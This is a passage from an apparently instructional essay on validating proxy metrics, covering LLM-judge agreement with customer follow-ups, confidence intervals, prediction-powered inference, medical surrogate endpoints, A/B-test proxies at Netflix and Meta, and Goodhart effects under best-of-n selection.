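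That statistic makes sense for a company that releases whatever passes, since a false pass releases a broken assistant to customers, while a false fail usually leads only to a retry. But the evidence here is thin. Quinn and colleagues describe the new guide's rate as roughly half the old one, although it is only a third lower. The whole difference between the guides in this test comes from three failures that only the new guide caught. The same three cases gave the non-significant result for agreement, so measuring false passes instead adds no data.

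### Agreement across versions and across single answers

A judge can be good at picking the better version of the assistant overall but poor at picking the better of two answers. Averaging explains much of the difference. Suppose the true averages of the company's versions have a variance of 25, and follow-up scores vary within each version by a further 375. The judge's score for each conversation equals the follow-up score plus an unrelated error with a variance of 1,200. Across single conversations, the correlation is √(400 / 1,600) = 0.50. If the company averages 1,000 conversations for each version, the variance of the judge's error falls to 1.2, and the correlation between the versions' averages is about 0.98.

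Averaging removes only errors that cancel. If the judge gives ten extra points to any version with a chatty style, the ten points remain no matter how many conversations the company averages. Agreement across versions can then be worse than agreement across single answers.

Machine translation has the longest record of measuring both. The organisers of WMT, the field's yearly conference, have compared automatic metrics with human ratings since 2008. WMT (2026) asked entrants to predict a quality score for each segment (a short stretch of text) and its translation. The 2026 values below come from *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team that reprints them from the organisers' findings.

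| Metric | Ranking translation systems | Scoring single segments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| gemba-poly (uses Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi22 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The two columns use different statistics, so the drop from left to right in every row means little on its own. The left column is soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, it compares the p-value for one system's lead under the human scores with the p-value under the metric's scores. The result is 1 minus the difference between the two p-values, averaged over all pairs. Two sets of random, unrelated p-values would get about 0.67. The right column is a Pearson correlation. It measures how closely the difference in the metric's scores for two translations of the same segment matches the difference in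 the human scores. A metric with no information would get about zero.

Scores can be compared fairly within a column, and the order of the metrics changes from one column to another. The LLM-based gemba-poly is better than COMET22 at ranking systems but clearly worse on single segments. The simple metric chrF, which counts short runs of characters that a translation shares with a human one, comes close to the best LLMs at ranking systems but falls well behind them on segments. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reported that large LLMs did well at the system level, but that older metrics that compare a translation with a human reference beat them on segments. In the 2026 results the strongest LLMs lead on both, so a team should not assume that last year's ranking of metrics still holds.

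A test by Tencent shows more plainly how hard it is to judge single outputs. It used 217 texts with three translations each and measured how often a rater preferred the same translation in a pair as a panel of experts. Tencent's own LLM-based metric, TransRubric, agreed with the experts on 59.9% of the 651 pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. The ten human annotators agreed on only 54.7% on average, even though the expert scores were revisions of the annotators' own. Yet a version of TransRubric with a different underlying model scored 0.920 for ranking systems on the WMT data. Much of the low agreement on single outputs therefore probably comes from noise in human ratings, or from translations too similar to separate.

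The company's two uses of its judge need different checks. It needs agreement across versions to choose one on Fridays, and agreement across drafts for the same customer to send the best of eight. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a similar contest for spoken language, reports soft pairwise accuracy for ranking systems and Kendall's tau for picking the best translation of a given source.

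A correlation across all conversations can be misleading when the judge is used to choose among drafts for the same customer. If the assistant nearly always solves password resets and rarely finds lost parcels, the scores of a judge that only recognised the topic would correlate well with the follow-ups. But all eight drafts for one customer are about the same topic, so that judge wouldn't help choose among them.

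### How many pairs are enough

A correlation from a sample has a margin of error, and Fisher's z is the standard way to calculate it. First convert the correlation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

With n pairs, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). Converting the values 1.96 standard errors below and above z back to correlations gives a 95% interval.

For r = 0.60, z is 0.693. With 50 pairs, the standard error is 0.146, and the interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.75. The company couldn't tell from an interval this wide whether its judge is mediocre or good. With 400 pairs, the interval is about 0.53 to 0.66. If the company also divides the correlation by a number to correct for noise in the follow-ups, it should divide both ends of the interval by that same number.

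Detecting a change takes more data, because both measurements are uncertain. Say the true correlation falls from 0.60 to 0.40, and the company wants an 80% chance of noticing. The number of pairs it needs in each period is:

n = 3 + 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / (z₁ − z₂))² = 3 + 2 × (2.80 / 0.270)² ≈ 220

With 50 pairs in each period, the comparison would detect the fall only about one time in four. Detecting a smaller fall, from 0.60 to 0.50, would take about 760 pairs in each period.

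These formulas assume independent pairs and roughly bell-shaped scores. Ten conversations with the same customer aren't independent, so they contain less information than conversations with ten different customers. If most scores bunch at one end, a bootstrap is safer. This method draws pairs from the sample with replacement, recomputes the correlation, and repeats both steps a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

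The sample size must also match the claim. For a claim about agreement across versions, the sample size is the number of versions, no matter how many conversations go into each average. With five versions, even a correlation of 0.95 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.42 to 0.997.

In *InferenceEvolve*, Wang, Zhao and Chen (2026) used language models to write and repeatedly improve programs that estimate the effect of a treatment, such as a job training scheme. The true effect for each person can't be observed in real data, so they built a proxy score from what can be observed and tested it on benchmarks with simulated answers. On one benchmark, the correlation between proxy scores and true scores was 0.97, but their supplement shows that it comes from only four pairs, one for each final run. With n = 4, the standard error of Fisher's z is 1, so the 95% interval for the correlation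 runs from about 0.13 to 0.999. The reported p-value of 0.03 is some evidence that the correlation is above zero, but the proxy could still be a poor one.

On two other benchmarks, the correlations were 0.77 from four pairs and 0.50 from three. The confidence interval for the first runs from about −0.74 to 0.99. The second has no interval because Fisher's formula divides by √(n − 3), which is zero for three pairs. On a fourth benchmark, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.99 across 76 intermediate versions of the programs. This is much better evidence, but it concerns only one component of the proxy, and versions from the same run may be too similar to count as independent cases.

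### Prediction-powered inference

So far the follow-ups have served to check the judge. They can also correct it, which gives a better estimate of the outcome than either source alone. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this in three steps:

1. Average the proxy over all the cases.
2. On the labelled cases, subtract the proxy from the ground truth and average the differences.
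3. Add the two averages.

The company's judge gives an average score of 74 over all 10,000 conversations. In a random sample of 200 with follow-ups, the average follow-up score is 58 and the judge's average score is 73. The judge therefore scores conversations about 15 points too high, and the estimate for the month is 74 + (58 − 73) = 59. This is one point higher than the follow-ups alone because, by the judge's scores, the 200 conversations were slightly worse than the month as a whole.

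The correction removes the judge's bias, and the large number of judge scores reduces the noise. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 for follow-up scores and 10 for judge scores, and their correlation is 0.48, as before. The follow-ups alone would give 58 ± 2.8, while the combined estimate would be 59 ± 2.4. The company would need about 260 follow-ups instead of 200 to get the narrower interval without the judge.

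In the general version, the company multiplies every judge score by a number λ in both averages. The best λ is close to the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviations, here 0.48 × 20 / 10 = 0.96, so leaving it at 1 loses almost no precision. If the judge's scores carry no information about the outcome, the best λ is zero and the estimate uses only the follow-ups.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method on six WMT datasets that have human scores for every segment. They hid most of those scores, estimated the difference in quality between two translation systems from the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. When they used an LLM metric alone, their 95% intervals were narrow but off-center, and contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After the correction, coverage was close to 95%, and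 the intervals were still narrower than those from the human scores alone.

They also found that having both systems translate the same texts nearly always helped. With different texts for each system, the variance of the combined estimate was between 11% and 167% higher on average, depending on the dataset. The support company can have both versions answer the same questions for expert review, but not for follow-ups, since each customer receives only one answer.

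Gao and colleagues found that, in simulations with few labelled cases, the standard test too often detected differences that didn't exist. They suggest a permutation test instead, which compares the observed result with the results obtained by randomly flipping the signs of the differences. This test doesn't require the differences to follow a bell-shaped distribution, but it does assume that they are symmetric.

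Darmon and colleagues prove that the correction reduces the total error only if the judge's bias is larger than σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the differences between the follow-up and judge scores and n is the number of follow-ups. In the example, this threshold is 17.5 / √200, or about 1.2 points. That is also the standard error of the company's estimate of the bias, so its 200 follow-ups could not reliably show that the bias was below the threshold. The company should make the correction unless it has other good evidence that the judge is unbiased.

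All of this assumes that the labelled cases represent the whole population. In the scam case, the first proxy put prevalence at 13.9%. Correcting it with the unweighted review queue lowered the estimate only to 10.7%, about three and a half times the reweighted estimate of 3.0%, because the correction used the proxy's average error on the kind of account that ends up in a queue. Without the sampling check, an analyst would have had a confidence interval around 10.7% and no indication that the estimate was wrong.

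### How many labels a judge can save

Gao and colleagues show that when unlabelled cases are plentiful, the share of human labels that a metric saves is about the square of a correlation. When comparing two systems, this is the correlation between their differences in human scores and their differences in metric scores on the same inputs. The same rule holds when estimating a single average, using the ordinary correlation between human and metric scores. A correlation of 0.30 saves 9% of the labels, 0.60 saves 36%, and about 0.71 saves half.

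For the newest models, an LLM judge may not save more than half the labels, because there may be no clearly stronger model to act as the judge. Gao and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt whose title states the limit: *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier: LLM as judge won't beat twice the data*. A judge worth at most twice the data saves at most half the labels.

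Noise in the ground truth also limits how many follow-ups a judge can save. Even a perfect judge would correlate at only 0.80 with the company's follow-up scores, so it could save at most 64% of them. The company's actual correlation is 0.48, which saves 23%, so a study that would have needed 400 follow-ups still needs about 310.

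## Testing whether raising the proxy raises the outcome

The company's correlation of 0.48 measures case-level agreement, which is how well the judge's scores track the follow-up scores across individual past conversations. But on Fridays the company needs to know whether more customers will have their problem solved if new instructions raise the judge's average by four points. That depends on effect-level agreement, which is how well the changes that interventions cause in the proxy track the changes they cause in the outcome.

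A score can agree with the outcome case by case because both depend on something no intervention can change. For example, a judge that scores cases only by topic, rating password resets above lost parcels, can agree well with the follow-ups, but new instructions don't change a case's topic.

Online platforms have the same problem with engagement. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. People who use a service a lot this week are more likely to be using it months later, partly because they have free time, which a redesign doesn't change. In one experiment, the music service Pandora varied its ad load for 21 months. Estimates of the ads' effects from ordinary user records, even with elaborate statistical adjustments, were often biased compared with the effects measured in the experiment,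 and some had the wrong sign.

### The surrogate paradox

An intervention can also affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the proxy. Take a treatment for which

outcome = 0.5 × proxy − 1.0 × treatment

where treatment is 1 for people who receive it and 0 for everyone else. The treatment raises each person's proxy by 1. That adds 0.5 to the outcome, but the direct effect subtracts 1.0, so everyone ends up 0.5 worse off.

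| Person | Proxy without treatment | Outcome without | Proxy with treatment | Outcome with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 2.0 | 5 | 1.5 |
| C | 6 | 3.0 | 7 | 2.5 |

The correlation between proxy and outcome is exactly 1 within each group, treated and untreated, and still 0.83 if an analyst pools all six pairs. The harm shows up only when the analyst compares average outcomes with and without the treatment.

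When a treatment moves the proxy and the outcome in opposite directions, statisticians call it the surrogate paradox. Manheim and Garrabrant classify such failures as causal forms of Goodhart's law. In the support company, the treatment might be an instruction to sound more certain. The judge's scores would rise, but customers who received a wrong answer would stop double-checking it.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

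The best-known medical example concerns heart attack survivors, who are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce many extra beats. By the 1980s doctors were prescribing drugs to suppress the extra beats, reasoning that this would reduce deaths. The number of extra beats was a surrogate endpoint, a quickly measured marker that stands in for an outcome such as survival.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that reasoning. Its investigators first gave patients the drugs openly to see who responded. They then randomised only patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed, so these patients had all already shown the desired change in the surrogate. For two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, 755 patients received a drug and 743 received a placebo.

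Debra Echt and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 on placebo (3.5%). The gap between those rates is about four times its standard error. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats, and extra heartbeats did predict death in untreated patients. More data on either point would have made the case for the drugs look stronger without revealing that they killed people.

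### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the year the investigators stopped giving those two drugs, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard for surrogates. Its central condition, as Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, state it, is that treatment and outcome are independent among people with the same surrogate value. Researchers usually turn the standard into four checks:

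- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The treatment changes the outcome.
- The surrogate predicts the outcome.
- Among people with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

The treatment in the table passes the first three and fails the last, because at any given proxy value, treated people have an outcome 1.0 lower than untreated people.

The last check is harder than the others because researchers have to show that an effect is absent. If they find no statistically significant leftover effect, the trial may have been too small to detect it. The comparison can also be biased even in a randomised trial, because randomisation doesn't determine which surrogate value each patient ends up with. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure and frailer patients start with higher pressure. Treated patients with a reading of 130 will then tend to be frailer than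 untreated patients with the same reading, so comparing them will make the drug look worse than it is.

The check also requires outcome data for treated people, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. Athey and colleagues note that the condition can't be tested if one dataset has the treatment and another has the outcome. And a surrogate that passes for one drug can fail for another that has different side effects.

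### Comparing effects across many trials

An alternative is to set aside the mechanism and look at the record. Researchers collect many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and each trial contributes one point: the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. They then fit a line:

effect on outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate + leftover

The share of the variation in outcome effects that the line explains is the trial-level R², a measure associated with the biostatistician Marc Buyse.

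This method can work even when the surrogate accounts for only part of a treatment's effect on the outcome. If every treatment in a class had the direct harm of 1.0 from the example, the line would have a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −1.0, and it would correctly predict harm from a treatment that raised the proxy by 1. If the direct harm varied between treatments, the points would scatter around the line and R² would be lower.

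Tomasz Burzykowski and Buyse used the line to define a threshold for decisions, called the surrogate threshold effect. This is the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the 95% prediction interval for the outcome effect excludes zero. Suppose the support company has followed up enough past changes to fit a line with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, and predictions from it have a standard error of 1.5 points. The lower end of the interval is 0.5 × judge gain − 1.96 × 1.5, which reaches zero at a judge gain of about 5.9 points. A four-point gain in the judge's score would be encouraging but not enough to predict a benefit with confidence.

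In cancer research, surrogates such as tumor shrinkage and time until the disease progresses often do poorly on this kind of test. *The Strength of Association Between Surrogate End Points and Survival in Oncology* (Prasad et al., 2015) reviewed published trial-level analyses. Just over half of the correlations with survival were 0.7 or lower, and fewer than a quarter were 0.85 or higher. At a correlation of 0.7, the surrogate explains about half of the variation in treatments' effects on survival (R² = 0.49). The results depend on the type of cancer and treatment, so a good record in one setting isn't evidence for another.

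The method also assumes that the new treatment resembles the old ones. A line fitted to twenty changes in the assistant's wording would be of little use for predicting the effect of letting the assistant issue refunds.

### The surrogate index

A single surrogate may miss one of the routes by which a treatment works. Athey and colleagues combine several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome, which they call a surrogate index. The method needs two datasets. One is an experiment with the treatment and the short-term measures but not the long-term outcome. The other is a set of ordinary records with the short-term measures and the long-term outcome but not the treatment. The analysis has three steps:

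1. In the ordinary records, fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term measures.
2. Use the model to predict the outcome for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average in the treatment group.

The support company could predict the follow-up score from both the judge's score and whether the customer writes in again within a week. Suppose that in past records, each extra judge point goes with a follow-up score 0.3 points higher, and a repeat message goes with one 20 points lower. New instructions raise the judge's average by 4 points but also raise the share of customers who write in again from 10% to 14%. The predicted gain is 0.3 × 4 − 20 × 0.04 = 0.4 points, much less than a prediction based on the judge's score alone.

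The prediction is right on average under three assumptions. The first, unconfoundedness, is that treatment is as good as random once the analyst adjusts for known differences between people. A randomised experiment guarantees this. The second, surrogacy, is Prentice's condition applied to all the short-term measures together. The third, comparability, is that people with the same short-term measures and background have the same expected long-term outcome in both datasets.

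Athey and colleagues give an example of this danger from online advertising. In data from informative ads, people who click often go on to buy. If the new ad being tested is clickbait, it raises clicks without raising interest, so an index based only on clicks predicts sales that don't happen. Adding time spent on the website to the index would probably reduce the error, because people who clicked by mistake tend to leave.

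Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a 1980s California job assistance program for welfare recipients. In Riverside, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the program and 1,040 to a control group, then tracked employment for nine years. The program raised the average quarterly employment rate over those 36 quarters by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term Riverside outcomes and tried to predict this effect from the first few quarters. Their ordinary records came from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and they ignored who had been in the program there.

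| Quarters of Riverside data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The middle column shows the estimate an analyst would get by assuming the effect so far will last. That estimate stays much too high for years, because Riverside pushed people to take any job quickly and the early advantage then faded. With six quarters of data, the index comes within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. For earnings, it predicts a gain of $239 a quarter, against a measured $249. With only one quarter of data, the index is far too low, so the method can fail when it has too little early data.

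Athey and colleagues also used the data they had put aside to check the assumptions. Surrogacy looks reasonable after six quarters, since the leftover effect of the program is 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.8. But the direct effect could still be about 2 points, nearly a third of the total. Comparability fails because people in Riverside had employment rates 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same early record, a difference three times its standard error. The evidence against comparability is even stronger with twelve quarters of data.

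The index may have worked despite this failure because a constant gap between places cancels when the analyst subtracts the control group from the treatment group, as it does in the paper's bias formula. The judge's constant 15-point surplus cancelled in the same way when versions were compared. But the gap cancels only if it doesn't vary with the short-term measures, and an analyst without the long-term results couldn't verify that. If Athey and colleagues drop the surrogacy assumption and rely only on the fact that each person is either employed or not, the possible effect ranges from −18.6 to 12.4 points. If they drop comparability instead, the range is −7.6 to 19.4 points.

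The GAIN result is good evidence for one index and one kind of program. Researchers know that six quarters of data are enough only because they could check the index against nine years of results. Athey and colleagues propose building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results, so that a new job program could use one of them.

### Choosing a proxy from past A/B tests

Large online companies have an advantage over medical researchers because they run thousands of A/B tests a year, each a randomised trial of two or more versions of a product. The experts in the workshop generally preferred proxies learned from past experiments to those learned from ordinary user records, though they noted that few platforms have a large, representative set of long-run experiments.

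A change's effect on a useful proxy should track its effect on the long-term outcome. The proxy should also be sensitive, meaning that a test of normal size can detect a change in it, but these two properties tend to conflict. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, measured both for 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. The long-term outcome was the number of daily active users in the last week of each 30-day experiment. The early value of that number correlated most strongly with the long-term effect but was the least sensitive metric. More sensitive metrics tended to track the long-term effect less well.

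The attenuation formula shows why a company might still choose the metric with the lower correlation. What matters for a decision is how well the estimated effect on the proxy, noise included, correlates with the true effect on the outcome:

usefulness = true correlation between effects × √(share of variance in estimated proxy effects that is real)

Suppose the support company is choosing between the judge's score and the rate of repeat messages.

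| Proxy | True correlation between effects | Real share, small tests | Usefulness, small tests | Usefulness, tests 20 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 0.6 | 60% | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Repeat messages | 0.9 | 10% | 0.28 | 0.75 |

The company should use the judge's score when its tests are small, because repeat messages, the better-aligned metric, are then nearly all noise. It should switch to repeat messages if its tests are twenty times larger. In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Nilesh Tripuraneni and colleagues at Google (2024) base their method on the fact that the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment in which a team will use it.

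Zito and colleagues instead search for weighted averages of metrics that are Pareto optimal for sensitivity and correlation, meaning that no other weighting improves one without worsening the other. The search produces a set of these averages, and the team still has to choose one, partly on product grounds.

Zito and colleagues tested their chosen proxy on more than 500 later experiments. It gave a statistically significant result 8.5 times as often as the early value of the long-term outcome. When the long-term effect was significant, the proxy detected it 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the early value. The proxy never moved significantly in the wrong direction in these experiments, although they have seen that happen in less than 1% of experiments in other analyses.

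The test is fair because the proxy's weights came from data that predates the experiments used to check it. But the direction of the long-term effect is clear only when that effect is statistically significant, and in most experiments on an insensitive outcome it isn't. When the long-term effect was not significant, it still tended to be positive on average if the proxy was positive. Zito and colleagues advise teams to try larger, longer or better-targeted experiments before building a proxy, because those measure the outcome directly.

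### How often the direction reverses

Most of the workshop's experts didn't consider reversals a common problem. They thought published accounts exaggerate how often they happen because a reversal makes a better story. They also agreed that an early measurement of the outcome itself is often hard to beat as a proxy.

The exceptions they named include aggressive monetisation in games, some pricing experiments, and changes to how a platform ranks content by quality. Facebook removed several quality signals from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above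 that of a comparison group. The support company has reason to be wary of short-term results, since much of what it changes is the quality of answers.

In one of the larger checks of whether a proxy leads to the same decisions as the real outcome, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied A/B tests at Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, they used 14 days of data to predict the average outcome over 63 days. They then compared the statistical conclusions from the predicted and measured outcomes for 1,098 test arms, each a new version of the product, and report that the conclusions agreed about 95% of the time.

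The 95% agreement figure makes the proxy sound better than it is. About 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so an analyst who always answered "no clear effect" would have been right about 79% of the time. Fourteen of the 63 days count towards both numbers, which guarantees some agreement. The 95% also seems slightly too high, because about 86.5% of the 14-day predictions were non-significant, and the gap between that and 79% limits agreement to about 92.5%.

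The figures for launches are more informative. Of the arms that Netflix would have launched based on the 14-day prediction, 79% had a significant benefit at 63 days (the precision). Netflix would have launched 65% of all the arms with a significant benefit at 63 days (the recall) and none that were significantly harmful by then.

A company that finds only 65% of its winners needs about one and a half times as many experiments to find the same number. But each test takes two weeks instead of nine, so Zhang and colleagues think the company would probably still find more winners in the same time. This assumes it has enough good ideas to fill the extra tests. The tests they studied all concerned personalisation algorithms, and 63 days is too short to catch a reversal like Facebook's.

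### Noise shared by two estimates

Comparing effects across experiments can mislead because the estimated effects on the proxy and the outcome usually come from the same users. If chance puts more easy cases in the treatment group, both estimates go up. Over many experiments, this creates a correlation between the estimates even if no treatment had any effect.

Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, write the problem in terms of covariance, which is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. With n users in each experiment, half of them in each group:

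covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + (4/n) × covariance across users

Suppose the support company runs many A/B tests with 400 customers each and collects both scores for every customer. With the same standard deviations as before (10 for the judge, 20 for the follow-ups) and the same correlation of 0.48, the covariance across customers is 96. Shared noise adds 4/400 × 96 = 0.96 to the covariance between estimated effects. Noise also adds 1 to the variance of the estimated effects on the judge's score and 4 to the variance of those on the follow-up score. If none of the changes affected either score, the estimated effects would still correlate at 0.96 / √(1 × 4) = 0.48, the same as the case-level correlation.

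The noise can even hide a harmful relationship. If the true effects on the two scores each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.30, changes that raise the judge's score tend to hurt customers. The estimated effects then have a covariance of −0.30 + 0.96 = 0.66 and variances of 2 and 5, so the company sees a correlation of 0.66 / √(2 × 5), or about +0.21.

Larger tests help because the noise term shrinks as n grows. Running more tests of the same size would only make the company more certain of the wrong number, since each test has the same amount of noise.

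Netflix corrects for the noise by subtracting it. A company can estimate the covariance across users very precisely from its whole user base, multiply it by 4/n, and subtract the result from the covariance of the estimated effects. In the example, the company subtracts 0.96 from 0.66 and recovers −0.30. It also subtracts 1 and 4 from the two variances, which leaves 1 for each. This version assumes the covariance across users is the same in every experiment. For cases where it isn't, Bibaut and colleagues offer a slower method that pairs each user's data only with averages that leave that user out, so that no user's noise enters both halves of a pair.

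They measured the size of the problem on 96 comparisons at Netflix, using one short-term and one long-term metric. When they cut each experiment down to a million users, the slope between the two sets of estimated effects was about 50% steeper than with 15 million users. Subtracting the noise reduced the typical bias in the covariance by about 63%, but they had no independent truth to compare against, so their benchmark was their own correction applied to the full experiments. The steeper slope in smaller samples is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on that benchmark.

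Shared noise also distorts estimates of how well a proxy would have guided past decisions. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) ask how much the long-term outcome would have gained if a company had decided all its past tests by a given rule, such as "launch whichever version raises the proxy most". If an analyst uses data from the same users both to pick the winners and to add up their gains, versions that did well by chance look better than they are. This overstates the value of a proxy that shares a lot of noise with the outcome, because the proxy tends to pick versions whose outcome was also high by chance.

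Their solution is to split the users in each past test into parts. The analyst uses the rule to pick a winner on one part and measures that winner's gain on the rest, then repeats this until every part has been used for measurement. This works because the luck that made a version win in one group of users doesn't carry over to the other.

Chou and colleagues used this method on 123 past tests at Netflix to compare the company's current launch rule with two rules based on a new proxy. One new rule looked far better than the other without splitting. With splitting, the two were about equal, and the one they recommended would have produced an estimated 33% more gain than the current rule. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, so chance remains a possible explanation. Netflix adopted the rule anyway, which is reasonable because switching was easy and the likely gain was large.

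### Meta's nonpayment proxy

A proxy can fail checks on individual cases and still be good enough for some decisions, as an example from Meta shows. A financial risk team wanted to know how its experiments affected nonpayment, but that outcome takes more than 60 days to settle, so the team built a model that predicts it immediately. Darmon and colleagues then compared predicted and final effects in 22 past experiments, which had 27 treatment arms in total.

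For individual cases, the predictions usually had the right direction but failed the checks on precision, including Pearson's correlation. Darmon and colleagues had expected this, because a few very large amounts make individual results noisy. The effects agreed much better:

| Check on the 27 arms | Result |
|---|---|
| R² between predicted and final effects | 0.82 |
| Slope of the line | 0.98 |
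| Arms with the right direction | 23 of 27 (85%) |
| Variation between arms beyond sampling noise | About zero |
| Average error when predicting an arm left out of the fit | 0.84 |
| Median standard error of an arm's final effect | 0.41 |

A slope near 1 means that when the predicted effect is twice as large, the final effect is also about twice as large. But the line was not accurate enough to predict the results of single experiments. When Darmon and colleagues left out one arm, refitted the line and predicted the missing effect, they were off by 0.84 on average, about twice the typical standard error. They attribute this to noise in the 60-day outcome rather than an unstable relationship. An average error this large is consistent with the lack of extra variation only if some arms were much noisier than the median. Those arms would raise the average error but have little weight in the fit.

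Meta therefore accepted the proxy as a guide to the direction of an effect but not to its size. The team uses the sign of the predicted effect to decide whether to go ahead. If it needs a range of plausible effects, it applies a correction based on the past experiments and widens the interval. If it needs an exact figure, it waits for the final outcome. About 300 experiments a year now use the proxy. The scam classifiers that Meta checked with the same software did not reach that stage.

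The evidence for direction is decent but not overwhelming. With 27 arms, a rate of 85% has a 95% interval from roughly 68% to 94%, and arms from the same experiment aren't fully independent. The predicted and final effects also come from the same experiments, so shared noise may have raised the R². Meta altered these numbers before publication, as it did the scam figures, so the decimals aren't reliable. A team that would lose a lot from one wrong launch should require stronger evidence. For example, it could act early only when the predicted effect is large and wait the 60 days when it is close to zero.

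## Why selecting on a proxy weakens its link to the outcome

A proxy that did well in past experiments can become less informative once a team selects on it, because the highest-scoring outputs that the team keeps differ from the outputs it used to check the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which selection weakens the link between score and outcome. These often occur together, but follow-up data can help tell them apart.

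### Four mechanisms

Regressional Goodhart affects every inexact proxy. A score is part outcome and part error, so selecting high scores also selects errors that raise the score. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives the example of basketball, where height correlates with skill, but among very tall people the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest. In the support company, the top-scoring draft is usually a good answer that the judge also overrated. If this is the only mechanism, selected answers that score 85 turn out as well as answers that scored 85 before selection began, and the old paired data correctly predict how far the winners fall short of their scores.

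Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches scores at which the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. A team may also fit a straight line to a narrow band of scores and miss a bend further out. If the company's paired sample covers scores from 50 to 90, the company has no evidence about an answer that scores 99. On a plot of follow-up scores against judge scores, the old line fits up to some point and fails above it, even for answers that scored that high when no optimiser was used.

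In causal Goodhart, an intervention raises the score through a path that doesn't affect the outcome, as in the surrogate paradox. Manheim describes a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more. The teacher starts giving marks for questions, and students ask ones that distract from learning. To check for this problem, the company should compare answers that have the same score, at a level it has seen before. If answers that reached 80 because of a new instruction solve fewer problems than answers that reached 80 without it, the instruction has raised the score without a matching gain in the outcome.

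In adversarial Goodhart, someone with other goals responds to the metric. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The company's equivalent might be contractors who write answer templates, are paid by the judge's score, and learn which phrases raise it. Such people exploit the other three mechanisms, so a plot of the scores may look the same as it does for those mechanisms. The difference is that the link between score and outcome weakens after people learn how the score affects them, and stays intact among contractors whose pay doesn't depend on the score.

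### Choosing the best of sixteen drafts

The effect of regressional Goodhart can be calculated in advance if scores and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution. Suppose the company drafts 16 answers for each customer and sends the one with the highest judge score. This method is called best-of-n, here with n = 16. Among drafts for the same customer, the correlation between the judge's score and the real outcome is 0.60. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore noise in the follow-ups and measure both quantities in standard deviations from their averages. Then:

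expected outcome = 0.60 × score

The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winning draft's expected outcome is therefore 0.60 × 1.77 = 1.06 standard deviations above the mean.

If the company assumed that the outcome had risen as much as the score, it would overestimate the gain by two thirds. But customers do get much better answers, and more drafts would improve them further. With 1,000 drafts, the score rises by 3.24 and the outcome by 1.94, so the gap between them grows from 0.71 to 1.30.

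### Why the correlation falls among selected answers

Now suppose the company keeps the top 10% of drafts by judge score and computes the correlation within that group. The relationship between score and outcome hasn't changed, but the correlation is about 0.29 instead of 0.60, which could be mistaken for a sign that the proxy is breaking down.

The cause is range restriction, the lowering of a correlation that comes from looking only at cases within a narrow band of scores. In the top 10%, the scores have a standard deviation of only 0.41, so they can explain little of the variation in outcomes. Everything else that affects the outcome varies as much as it did before. If u is the standard deviation of scores within the group divided by their standard deviation overall, then:

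r within the group = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

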